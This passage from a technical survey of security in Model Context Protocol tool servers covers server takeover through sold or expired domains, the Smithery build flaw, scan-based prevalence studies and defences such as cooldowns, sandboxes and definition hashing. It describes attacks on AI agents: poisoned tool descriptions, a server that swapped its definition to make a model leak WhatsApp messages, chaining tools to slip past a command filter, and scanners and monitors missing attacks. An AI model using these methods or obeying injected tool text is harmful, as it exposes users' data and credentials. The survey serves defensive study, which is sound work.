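The simplest rule would be to ask the user for approval whenever a tool's definition changes. Ameur and colleagues estimated the burden from 604 releases of 39 MCP packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Someone who used all 39 packages and installed every release in the sample would have faced 2,004 requests to approve changes to existing tools. Of these, 807 concerned only a description or title.

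One rule covers when a tool may accept something it didn't accept before. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands, let the model choose which command-line interpreter runs them. Every old request still worked, so an ordinary compatibility check would have found no problem. But restrictions a user wrote for one interpreter might not hold in another.

This rule reduced the number of requests to 645. It also ignores descriptions, so it would let a poisoned description through. A host could apply the rule to parameters and check descriptions separately, but that check would have the same weaknesses as other filters. In a staged test where the server changed its behavior but kept the same definition, the attack succeeded under every rule, including the one that requires approval for every definition change.

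All the packages in the study ran locally, so remote servers may change more or less often. Ameur and colleagues concede that even 645 requests in 21 months could lead people to click "approve" without reading. Asking for approval again makes most sense when a tool gains a new power, such as writing files or sending data out. Browsers already work this way, disabling an extension when an update needs more permissions.

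### How control passes to someone else

An operator who has been honest for years may lose control of the server, give it up or sell it. A buyer may receive the domain, the hosting account and any login tokens stored on the server. A permission that the user granted to a small calendar company could then pass to a company the user has never heard of, without any change to the user's configuration.

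Domain checks don't detect the sale of a server if its domain is sold with it. The MCP Registry verifies only that a publisher controls the domain, which the buyer now does. OpenAI requires a new submission before a plugin can move to a different domain. This helps against redirection, but doesn't affect a buyer who keeps the old domain. An attacker who takes over the operator's hosting account can also keep using the same domain. New code on a remote server can reach every user on their next call, whereas a malicious package release reaches only the people who install it.

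If an operator lets a domain expire, someone else can register it, set up a server there and obtain a valid security certificate. If a host still has the address in its configuration, the new server looks like the old one coming back online. npm's trusted-publishing flaw had a similar cause, since a stranger could take over an abandoned GitHub name that npm still trusted.

OX Security looked for such domains in its October 2026 study of 15,465 listings in five registries. After removing duplicates, it had 5,095 hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies a server). About 117 of these, or 2.3%, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

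Only those six were open to this takeover at the time, and OX doesn't report that anyone had bought them or that users still had them configured. An attacker would gain little from a server no one still used, but buying all six would have cost at most $72 for the first year, so even a few forgotten configurations could make the purchase worthwhile.

How users log in determines which credentials the new owner receives. The July specification ties an application's login credentials to the service that issued them, so a new owner couldn't collect them by switching to a different login service. An API key stored in the user's configuration lacks this protection, because the host sends it to whoever now controls the server's address.

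OX also found that 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, and that 0.45%, or about 23, used services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. A foreign server isn't necessarily less safe, but a company with rules about where its data may go would need to know the server's location. An operator can also start on an American machine and later send the traffic elsewhere.

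### The Smithery flaw

Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, also hosts servers for their developers. A developer submits a GitHub repository, and Smithery runs it as a server. In June 2025, researchers at GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed passwords and keys, discovered that one malicious submission could give an attacker control of thousands of other servers.

Each submission included a settings file that named the folder to build from, but Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the submitted repository. Researchers at GitGuardian named the folder above the repository, which was the home folder of the account that built the servers. Their build instructions copied out a list of the files there, and then a file that held a login token for Fly.io, the company whose machines Smithery used.

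The build process needed the token from the leaked file only to store finished server images, but the token also gave control over the machines. It covered 3,243 applications, mostly hosted MCP servers but also parts of Smithery's own systems. GitGuardian ran a command with full administrator rights on one of these applications. It then recorded the traffic arriving at a server and found a client's Brave Search API key in one of the requests.

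An attacker could have done the same across the platform, collecting keys as users sent them or changing the results that the servers returned to models. GitGuardian says this could have exposed the secrets of thousands of customers. It reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because it doesn't explain how anyone checked.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the exposed token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account four months later.

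Users of the hosted servers could have been exposed even if the servers' developers had done nothing wrong. Each server would have kept its address, and the attacker could have left its tool definitions unchanged. In that case, a host that compared definitions every minute would have found no change.

GitGuardian adds that most MCP servers use long-lived API keys rather than OAuth. OAuth can limit what a stolen credential can do and how long it works, but it doesn't eliminate the damage. Earlier in 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens held by the software company Salesloft and used them to reach its customers' data.

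### Local or remote

FutureSearch moved to a remote server to keep poisoned dependencies off users' computers. It also wanted everyone to use one audited version under its control. This control mainly benefits FutureSearch, which runs the server. Its customers have to trust that the audit took place and that the server still runs the audited version.

A malicious local server can search one user's files, while a malicious remote server gets only what hosts and users send it. However, the remote server may get this from all its users at once, along with any keys it holds for their accounts.

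The risk of using a remote server depends largely on whether its operator already has the user's data. If a company runs a remote server for its own service, it already has the user's records, and a local server would have to contact the company anyway. The remote server therefore adds little exposure, and it keeps unfamiliar code off the user's machine. If a stranger runs a server that connects the user to someone else's email service, the stranger can also read the messages and may hold the login. In that case, a pinned local server in a sandbox is usually better.

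Anthropic gives broadly similar advice, recommending remote connectors for internet services and public interfaces, and local extensions for local files and sensitive company data. An organization can also run an open-source server on its own machines, as FutureSearch does with its server. This keeps the code off employees' laptops without sending the data to a third party, but the organization must lock the server's dependencies and install security updates itself.

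## How many public tool servers are flawed or change

The risk of using a public tool server, local or remote, depends partly on how many are flawed and how often they change. Several groups have scanned thousands of servers, and their headline figures for the share with problems range from about 1% to more than 90%. The figures differ mostly because the groups examined different servers and counted different things as problems.

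### Surveys from 2025

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They took 343 from a list that Anthropic maintained and found the other 1,556 by searching GitHub for code that used the MCP SDKs. To exclude toy projects, they dropped all servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which left 583. SonarQube, a program that checks source code against general security rules, reported vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583, which is the source of the often-quoted 7.2%.

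The most common problem was a password or key left in the published code, which affected 3.6% of the servers. Only five servers had more than five vulnerabilities. All five were existing products that had added MCP as an extra feature, and 85% of their problems were in configuration files.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* also reports "potential tool poisoning" in 5.5% of servers, which is four of the 73 that the researchers got the scanner mcp-scan to work on. Even if all four cases are genuine, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

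For comparison, the paper cites earlier studies in which 46% of Python packages had at least one security issue and 40% of JavaScript packages depended on code with known vulnerabilities. These figures don't show that tool servers are safer than ordinary packages. The 7.2% for tool servers counts flaws in the servers' own code, while the JavaScript figure counts flaws in dependencies and the Python figure comes from an analysis with different rules.

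Guo and colleagues checked whether listed projects were real and maintained. They discarded more than half of the marketplace entries as invalid or low-value, which left 8,401 projects, including 8,060 servers. MCP Market had the lowest pass rate, at 26.4% of its 14,280 server records.

Of the valid servers, developers had updated 40.9% within the past 90 days and left 21.9% untouched for over a year. The second figure is hard to believe because the data are from 2025 and MCP came out in late November 2024, so these projects would have to date from its first weeks or from before it existed. Some of them may not be tool servers.

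Li and Gao gathered the largest collection, 67,057 entries from six registries, in the summer of 2025. They ran a scanner on four of the registries, where it could extract tools from about 31,000 listings, and it flagged 833 servers as vulnerable, or about 2.7%. The rate ranged from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.4% in MCP.so. They reviewed 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37, counting a flaw as real if a tool passed its input to a dangerous function without checking it.

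Most of the 18 servers with suspicious descriptions were demonstrations, including one that its author made vulnerable on purpose for teaching. Five others were ordinary servers whose descriptions included instructions for the model to use another tool, such as an instruction in an email tool's description to mark messages as handled after listing them.

Li and Gao also looked for servers that a stranger could take over. They found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts and 304 that pointed to renamed ones, all with old account names that were free to register. They checked only whether the account name was available, so GitHub's block on reusing the names of popular repositories may have protected some of these. Nine server owners had pasted their own GitHub tokens into setup examples on MCP.so, and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. When the researchers collected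 the data again, they found only one token, which had expired.

### The registry census of August 2026

Kraishan examined the entire official MCP Registry instead of sampling marketplaces. Of its 21,643 servers, 17,190 listed a GitHub repository that the study could look up. Some of those repositories had disappeared and others yielded no usable files, which left 14,353 servers with code to scan, or 66.3% of the registry. The percentages below exclude the remaining third, so they cannot show whether closed-source servers are better or worse than open ones.

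The scanner searched the code for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of problem. It flagged at least one possible problem in 15.2% of the servers and a high-severity one in 11.1%. Most high-severity findings concerned servers open to the network without a login. Typically the code accepted connections from any machine or requests from any website, or switched authentication off. Kraishan attributes this largely to the templates and frameworks that developers start from, where these settings are the easiest choice.

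A text pattern can find a line that runs a command, but it can't tell whether a stranger controls what the command contains. Kraishan therefore checked 42 findings by hand from each of the seven classes that had any. The share that turned out to be real is the scanner's **precision** for that class. For command injection, where an attacker's input ends up in a command that the server runs, only 7 of the 42 were real. The correction works like this:

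```
152 flagged servers ÷ 14,353 scanned ≈ 1.06%
7 real findings ÷ 42 checked         ≈ 0.167
1.06% × 0.167                        ≈ 0.18%
```

The estimate falls from 152 servers to about 25. Other classes lost much less:

| Possible problem | Servers flagged | Real findings out of 42 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no version limit | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
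| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Broader permissions than necessary | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Passes the caller's login token to another service | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | – | – |

Missing logins, command injection and passed-on tokens are the three high-severity classes with findings. Kraishan puts the sum of their corrected shares at roughly 7.6%, compared with 11.1% before the correction. The sum counts a server twice if it has two of these problems, but fewer than 2% of servers had findings in more than one class of any severity.

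The scanner looked only for dependencies with no version limit at all, but most of the packages that FutureSearch found open to the malicious LiteLLM releases set a minimum version. The dependency figure therefore doesn't show that 97% of servers would have been safe from that attack.

The 7.6% figure is uncertain, partly because one person did all the checking, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. Written rules reduced this problem and required unclear cases to count as false alarms. The samples were also small. For command injection, 7 of 42 findings were real, so the scanner's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 31%. The correction also applies the precision of a single finding to a whole server. A server with several findings is more likely to have at least one real one, so the corrected figures may be somewhat too low.

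Problems that the scanner missed could matter more. Kraishan inspected 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real problems in two, both involving login tokens. The paper treats this 1.7% miss rate as small, but the rate is per file, and the scan covered 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, the scanner missed problems in about 4,100 files, compared with the 4,719 findings it reported. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they are a good reason to read 7.6% as a minimum, and the paper itself describes its corrected values that way.

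The scanner found no tool descriptions with the kind of hidden instructions that researchers have demonstrated. Kraishan calculates that the true rate of such overt poisoning is at most 0.027%, or about four of the scanned servers. This limit seems too low, because the scanner could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Using that smaller number raises the limit to about 0.09%. Either way, openly poisoned descriptions are rare in the registry, though a scan for known phrases would miss disguised instructions.

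### Why the published rates can't be compared

The scanner's precision ranged from 17% for command injection to 93% for unlimited dependencies. A survey that mostly reports command injection could therefore overstate the number of flaws sixfold. Without a check like Kraishan's, a reader can't tell whether one group of servers is worse than another or was just scanned less accurately.

The 7.2% reported by Hasan and colleagues and the corrected 7.6% are close only by coincidence, so the match doesn't confirm either figure. Half of the affected servers in the earlier survey had exposed credentials, a problem that hardly appears in the census. The earlier survey also excluded servers with fewer than ten stars, while the median server in the census had one star.

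Scans that use AI models need the same caution. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a model flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and a second pass by the same model kept just over 15,000. A different company's model then checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and accepted only 438, or 19%, which went on to manual review.

In TrendAI's follow-up, *Stars Don't Save You*, the share of flawed servers depends heavily on whether a missing login counts as an issue. The audit found issues in 5,832 of 9,695 servers, or 60%, but for 3,573 of them the only issue was that they required no login. TrendAI decided that this was not alarming enough by itself and dropped those servers, which cut the share to 23%. That decision is reasonable for a local server that uses stdio, since only the host that started it can send it requests, but more doubtful for a server that anyone on the internet can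 reach.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers of that second kind by contacting them, and found that nearly all lacked OAuth. Servers without OAuth aren't necessarily open to abuse by strangers, because they may check an API key instead or offer only public information. Zhao and colleagues counted servers with at least one tool that could be used in the data thefts they had demonstrated, even if the tool worked as intended. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) used an AI tool to look for code that might be malicious, but concedes that careless developers publish similar code without meaning harm.

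| Survey | Servers examined | Headline share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 listings with extractable tools | 2.7% | Dangerous functions that a tool's input may reach |
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 with at least ten stars | 7.2% | Vulnerabilities reported by SonarQube |
| VirusTotal | 17,845 GitHub repositories | Nearly 8% | Code that looked possibly malicious |
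| Kraishan | 14,353 in the official registry | 11.1%, or 7.6% corrected | High-severity code patterns |
| TrendAI | 9,695 on GitHub | 60%, or 23% without those that only lacked a login | Issues found in an AI-assisted audit |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,360 | 27.2% | Tools with a risky ability |
| *Exposed by Design* | Servers reachable over the internet | 91.8% | No OAuth login |

Some surveys count reports instead of servers. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers. They tried to reproduce 150 of the reports in an isolated sandbox and succeeded with 124, or 83%. A reproduced report is stronger evidence than a pattern match because the reported effect occurred. The researchers warn that the total number of reports doesn't measure how common vulnerabilities are.

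Nearly a third of their reports involve two or more tools on the same server. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deleting files, and another that writes files. An attacker who can steer the model can have it write a forbidden command into a script and then run the script. The first tool allows this because it checks only the text of the command, not the script's contents. A scanner that checks one tool at a time would miss this combination. Whether it counts as a flaw depends on who gives the instructions, since the computer's owner could delete the same files in a terminal.

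### Flaws are not attacks

None of these surveys measured how often anyone exploited the flaws. Publicly confirmed vulnerabilities are also far fewer than the estimates. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* started from 119 CVE records that seemed to concern MCP and could validate 24 as of February 2026. The scanners may still be right, because a flaw gets a CVE only after somebody investigates the server and reports it, and few people will do this for a project with no users. But a figure such as "one server in nine" counts servers whose code might be dangerous, not victims or known attacks.

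The scans can also miss deliberate attacks. The census covered eight kinds of weakness, and the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp fits none of them. The MIOU servers downloaded their malware only after starting, so a scan of their published code would not have included it. A registry with a low rate of flaws could therefore still contain several malicious servers.

### How often listings change

Kraishan also compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, meaning the listing's identifiers stayed the same while its text or destination changed. Most silent changes were harmless-looking edits to the description, which 36.4% of the multi-version servers had reworded.

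More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan assumes that most of these were routine migrations, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover. Just over a third of the version records had a remote address, so the rate among remote servers is probably well above 4.2%.

The paper presents these moves as a danger to people who have already installed the server, but they are at risk only if their host looks up the address in the registry again. A host with the old address in its configuration keeps contacting the old machine, so the people at risk are those who install the server after the change. The 370 don't include cases where an operator keeps the address and forwards the traffic elsewhere, because forwarding leaves no trace in the registry.

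Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that both are signs of a disorganized project. But the comparison didn't adjust for server age or amount of code. Older servers have more findings and have had more time to change, so age could explain part of the link.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry through 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Of the 18,748 servers that appeared often enough to compare, 75.2% never changed their listing. About 11.9% of the servers present at the start of a 30-day period changed something in their listing during that period, and only 3.3% changed their description.

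Half of the servers in the census changed, but that figure leaves out every server with a single version. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of the full registry, close to the roughly 25% in Bharti's study. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the census covers eleven months instead of three, and Bharti counted a change in any field of the listing.

Bharti also shows how easily one can exaggerate the rate of change. On a typical day, 1.465% of listings changed. If a different set of servers changed each day by chance, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

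```
1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 0.358, or about 36%
```

The measured share was a third of that, because the same servers kept changing. The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes. New servers also changed more often than old ones. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from about 20 changes per 1,000 servers a day in the first week to about 7 in the tenth.

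Bharti tested rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. On later data, rechecking the top 5% caught only about a fifth of the existing servers whose descriptions went on to change. Few servers had any earlier description change to go by, and the method could not cover new servers.

Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner that judges servers by their descriptions, and so has an interest in concluding that descriptions need constant rechecking. But all the data except the scanner's own records are public, and the finding that three quarters of listings never changed does little to promote the service. The study also reports an unflattering result for the scanner, that 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts concerned text the registry no longer published. About half of those 747 had been out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy.

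Neither study could detect changes in tool definitions, because the registry doesn't store them. The description in a listing is a summary of at most 100 characters, separate from the text that the server sends to the model.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools directly, using packages on npm and servers hosted on Smithery. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. On npm, most of the changes were new tools or reworded descriptions. The project was designed to study changing servers, so the servers in its sample may change more than most. Still, the figures suggest that a review of a server's tools can go out of date much sooner than its registry entry would indicate.

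Remote servers also disappear. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. *Exposed by Design* reports a much faster loss, with 41.6% of its confirmed servers gone about three days later. Yet only 133 registry listings, or 0.7%, had gone missing at the end of Bharti's study. Many names may therefore stay listed after their servers are gone, which becomes dangerous if the domain expires too.

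### What stars and recent updates say about safety

Users who can't read code may judge a project by its stars, but in the census, the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings. Among servers of the same age and size, however, the odds of a high-severity finding were about a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for one with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and doubling the number of scanned files raised the odds by nearly 60%. Part of that increase may come from false alarms, which are more likely when the scanner checks a larger project.

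Kraishan also divided the servers into ten equal groups by popularity. The rate of high-severity findings was lowest in the most popular tenth, at 7.5%, and highest in the second-least popular tenth, at 18.6%. Nearly half of the servers had no stars, so every server in the second-least popular tenth must have had none, and only the way the analysis ordered ties separated them from other servers with no stars. Kraishan's suggestion that these servers might have just enough visibility to attract users but not reviewers therefore can't explain their higher rate.

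TrendAI found that the average number of issues per server was similar at every level of popularity and barely varied with the number of code changes. The averages seem to cover only servers that had issues. If so, they show that flawed popular servers have about as many issues as flawed unpopular ones, but not whether popular servers are less likely to be flawed. TrendAI's point that a flaw in a popular server reaches more people is more convincing. Stars are also easy to fake, as the MIOU campaign showed.

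Kraishan also found no reliable difference between servers updated within the past 180 days and the rest. The test was weak, though, because the median repository had been updated only 16 days before the census, leaving few neglected servers for comparison. Archived servers had about 50% higher odds of a high-severity finding. Archived projects also normally get no more fixes, which is a good reason to avoid them regardless.

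The publisher's identity may be more informative. In the survey by Hasan and colleagues, SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the 61 servers that companies maintained for their own products. If these servers had shared the overall rate of 7.2%, the chance of finding none would have been only about 1%. However, TrendAI found no significant difference in the average number of issues between servers with and without a directory's "verified" badge, and some directories award the badge for confirmed ownership or popularity without thoroughly reviewing the code.

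## What developers can do, and what each measure would have stopped

A project's stars, badges and recent updates are poor guides to its safety, so developers need precautions that still work when they have misjudged a dependency. Most of these precautions limit which code an installer may fetch or what that code can access when it runs.

### Lock files and frozen installs

PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce a lock file, because it records version numbers without hashes. It suggests `uv lock`, `pip-compile --generate-hashes` or pipenv instead. In *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM, also recommends turning on pip's strict hash-checking mode with `--require-hashes`.

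For a tool server, the user also has to stop the launcher from choosing packages. This means installing the server once from a lock file and then having the host start the installed program directly. The difference in the host's configuration is small:

```
uvx example-server@1.4.0
/home/user/servers/example/.venv/bin/example-server
```

The first line lets uvx assemble the environment, while the second starts a program already on disk. Corelight froze its five servers this way, and their packages did not change.

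The main drawback is that somebody has to install every security fix. If a server has no published lock file, its user also has to create one, preferably with a cooldown to keep out a malicious release published only hours earlier.

Server authors can spare their users much of this. Corelight notified the maintainers or distributors of the 23 servers whose recommended installation fetched fresh dependencies. Zorz reports that one vendor is now repackaging its server and that a company that hosts an exchange for AI agents has started checking submissions for the problem.

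A lock file can also stop an attack that no reviewer could detect. In January 2026, SafeDep demonstrated one with a Python script that named a dependency but no version. During the review, the dependency was harmless or didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious release later, and the next run of the script would install it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says that pinning and lock files would prevent this attack with almost no effort from the script's author. But the script's author may be the attacker, in which case the marketplace or the user has to require the lock file.

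Mozilla.ai suggests two further measures. A developer can compare a package with its source code, which would have exposed the startup file in LiteLLM's bad release, since that file was on PyPI but not on GitHub. This is slow for an application with hundreds of dependencies. A company can also run a private mirror, its own copy of a registry that serves only versions it has vetted, so that one person's check protects everyone at the company.

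### Cooldowns

With a cooldown, an installer picks the newest release that is old enough. PyPI's example uses three days, written `P3D`. These are the settings for a whole computer, in uv's configuration file and then in pip's:

```
exclude-newer = "P3D"

[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

PyPI recommends setting a cooldown for the whole computer so that it applies whenever somebody runs pip or uv. A setting in one project's folder may not cover a tool server, which has its own environment.

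Other installers have similar settings under different names. Willison (2026) lists those for pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm, and Willison also gives the versions of pip and npm that introduced theirs:

| Installer | Setting | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | Version 10.16, September 2025 |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate`, in minutes | Version 4.10.0, September 2025 |
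| npm | `min-release-age` | Version 11.10.0, February 2026 |
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to` | Version 26.0, January 2026, for fixed dates; 26.1, April 2026, for a number of days |

A three-day cooldown would have blocked LiteLLM's bad versions, which were available for about two and a half hours. It would also have blocked a malicious release of telnyx, another Python package, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's count of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Ten attacks are too few for a reliable rate, but the count suggests that a one-week cooldown is sensible.

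A cooldown does not block a malicious release that goes undetected for longer than the cooldown lasts. Koi exposed the malicious version of postmark-mcp eight days after its release, so a three-day cooldown would have left developers exposed for about five days, and a seven-day cooldown for about one day.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used GitHub's automatic update service. In the ten months after GitHub introduced cooldowns, 135 of them, or about 9%, adopted one. Seven days was the most common choice. Warnings from programs that check a project's settings prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security. One repository had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so its cooldown delayed nothing.

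Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait rely on somebody else to discover the bad release. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) accepts that cooldowns are easy, but not that they are free or highly effective. The LiteLLM attack supports Paterson's point, because it was discovered when the malware crashed a victim's laptop, and if everyone had waited three days, that crash would have come three days later.

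Other discoveries didn't depend on a victim, however. Koi's scanner flagged postmark-mcp, and an outside researcher reported the TanStack releases within half an hour. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) argues that the security industry now catches many bad releases within hours or days, so waiting a week brings a large benefit for little trouble. Semgrep sells such detection, but the argument holds as long as scanners keep examining new releases on the day they appear.

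### When a security fix can't wait

A cooldown also delays fixes for known flaws, which attackers can often read about as soon as the fixes are released. Savio argues in *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* that ordinary vulnerabilities are the more frequent danger and that a flat cooldown conflicts with the tools that deal with them. For example, if an update tool makes a project require the fixed version while the cooldown forbids it, installation fails because no version is acceptable.

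PyPI's answer is to combine the cooldown with a vulnerability scanner and to make exceptions. Dependabot and Renovate, another automatic update tool, skip the cooldown by default for security updates. A developer can also override it by hand, setting the waiting time to zero days and naming the exact version:

```
python -m pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D simplepackage==26.3.31
```

The override applies to the whole command, so pip may also install brand-new releases of the package's dependencies. A developer with a lock file can avoid this by changing only the entry for the package that needs the fix.

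An exception to the cooldown makes sense when the flaw affects the application. The MCP Python SDK's flaw in handling logins, fixed in September, never affected local clients that used stdio, so developers of those clients could have waited out the cooldown. Developers should look for a published advisory before making an exception, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix.

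### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox limits what a program can do even if its code is malicious. The developer chooses which folders the server may use and which network addresses it may contact, and the operating system blocks everything else. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May 2026, names AppContainers for Windows and seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux for Linux. It also recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only listed addresses.

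How hard a server is to sandbox depends on what it does. A weather server needs access to only one network address and no folders, so its rules take minutes to write. A server that browses the web needs access to almost any address, and one that runs commands for a programmer needs access to much of the project. A sandbox strict enough to stop most thefts would also keep these two servers from doing their jobs.

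A list of allowed addresses would have made the LiteLLM theft much harder, because the malware sent the stolen data to an address that no application needed. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* claims that a similar list, or simple traffic monitoring, could have exposed a server that stole emails. The article doesn't name the server, but its description fits postmark-mcp. If that is the server, the claim is wrong, because the stolen copies left through Postmark's own service. A company using the server would have needed a proxy that could read each message and reject unexpected recipients.

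Developers can also monitor programs instead of blocking them. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, each in its own container, including the requests that programs made to the operating system. The default rules of Falco, an open-source monitor for Linux, flagged every session, harmless or not. The rules treat starting a command line or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, but coding agents routinely do both.

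Detectors that the researchers trained on such sessions did much better. One caught 92.2% of the attacks by tampered tool servers, with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. That rate would still be a burden if attacks were rare. With one attack in 1,000 sessions, it would mean:

```
999 × 0.038 ≈ 38 false alarms for one real attack
```

The researchers also tested this detector on the same kinds of attack it was trained on. It examined each session only after the session ended, so it could help a company discover a theft and replace the stolen keys, but not prevent the theft.

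### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A tool server often needs a key or token, and many users give it one that grants far more access than it needs. The NSA gives the example of the GitHub tool server, which may receive read and write access to all of a user's repositories. A malicious tool could then copy text from a private repository into a public one. A read-only token for a single repository would prevent this.

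Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. The NSA notes that MCP recommends expiry and rotation but doesn't require them. Short-lived credentials also require more setup and more frequent logins, and some services offer only a single key with full access.

Short-lived credentials don't help while the attacker's code is still running. The TanStack attackers took a token that was valid for minutes and used it immediately. Malware that stays on a machine can steal each new credential as it arrives. No limit on permissions would have stopped postmark-mcp, since an email server must be able to send email.

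### Approved-server lists and gateways

An organization can restrict employees to servers that somebody has checked. It can enforce this through the host applications or a gateway, a program that passes messages between hosts and servers and can log or refuse them. Zhao and colleagues suggest several levels of trust, with official or signed servers ranked above community ones. The NSA advises keeping an inventory of every deployed server, with its version and patch history, and regularly scanning the network for unapproved servers.

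Reviews take time, and employees who have to wait may install the server anyway. A list of approved server names is also a weak control, because a hijacked server keeps its name. The list would be stronger if each entry also pinned the complete command and the lock file.

A gateway can inspect messages but can't monitor what a local server does on the user's disk, so the MIOU servers could have stolen passwords without sending anything through it. A gateway may also hold the credentials for many servers, which makes it a valuable target, as LiteLLM's was. The NSA calls security proxies for MCP limited and still maturing, and advises caution with sensitive data. According to *Compatibility at a Cost*, existing MCP security tools examine servers but not the SDKs they are built on.

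### How well scanners judge a server

A reviewer with hundreds of servers to check will want a scanner. Two evaluations from 2026 compared how often scanners flagged bad servers and how often they flagged the rest:

| Evaluation | Scanner | Bad cases flagged | Other cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Cisco's mcp-scanner, fixed text rules | 15.9% of 731 | 16.3% of 1,140 |
| *VIPER-MCP* | Cisco's scanner, AI judgment | 26.9% of 130 | 24.6% of 130 |
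| *VIPER-MCP* | MCPSafetyScanner | 36.2% of 130 | 43.1% of 130 |

In all three rows, a warning from the scanner was almost useless. MCPSafetyScanner flagged servers without a known flaw more often than vulnerable ones. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), it often treated ordinary abilities, such as reading files, as evidence of a compromise. Cisco's scanner judged the tools' descriptions, but the flaws were in the code.

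The false-alarm rate in the first row may be overstated. King and colleagues counted sessions rather than servers, and they counted a session as harmless if the attack had no effect, even when the server had been tampered with, so some of the "false" alarms may have been correct. The low detection rate is harder to excuse, because the scanner's rules looked for phrases from published attacks and the researchers had worded theirs differently.

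Zha and colleagues compared their scanner with others on 100 servers, checking every report by trying to reproduce it:

| Scanner | Flaws reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 |
| The researchers' own tool | 150 | 124 (83%) |

Even the best scanner in this test, the researchers' own tool, missed many flaws, including 43 real ones that AI-Infra-Guard found. A team that wants fewer false alarms has to accept more missed flaws. When the researchers switched off their tool's filters, it found 44 more real flaws but also produced 325 more reports that they couldn't confirm.

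Each of the three studies promotes its own scanner or detector. Two of them also looked for accidental coding flaws, while some of the commercial tools mainly look for malicious text. Scanners do better with openly malicious code. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao and colleagues found that AI-Infra-Guard caught all ten servers with malicious startup code and eight of ten with a malicious launch command. Each scan cost about $0.50, which is cheap for a first review, but took about ten minutes, which is slow for a check at every start.

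### Stored hashes of tool definitions

A host can protect users against changes to tool definitions after approval by storing a hash of each one. When the user approves a server, the host puts each tool's name, description and parameters in a fixed order and hashes them. Whenever it receives the tool list again, it recomputes the hashes and blocks any tool whose hash has changed until the user approves the new definition.

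The NSA describes a demonstration attack that this measure would have caught. A malicious server presented a harmless tool definition at installation and replaced it after the second use. The new text led the model to expose the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server.

The hash stays the same if only the server's code changes. King and colleagues wrote 82 malicious modifications for real tool servers, and 52 of them left the definitions unchanged, so comparing hashes could have revealed at most 30. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, and real attackers may favor different ones. But if hosts started checking definitions, attackers would have good reason to leave them unchanged.

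Computing a hash costs almost nothing, so the main cost is the repeated requests for approval.

### The measures against known cases

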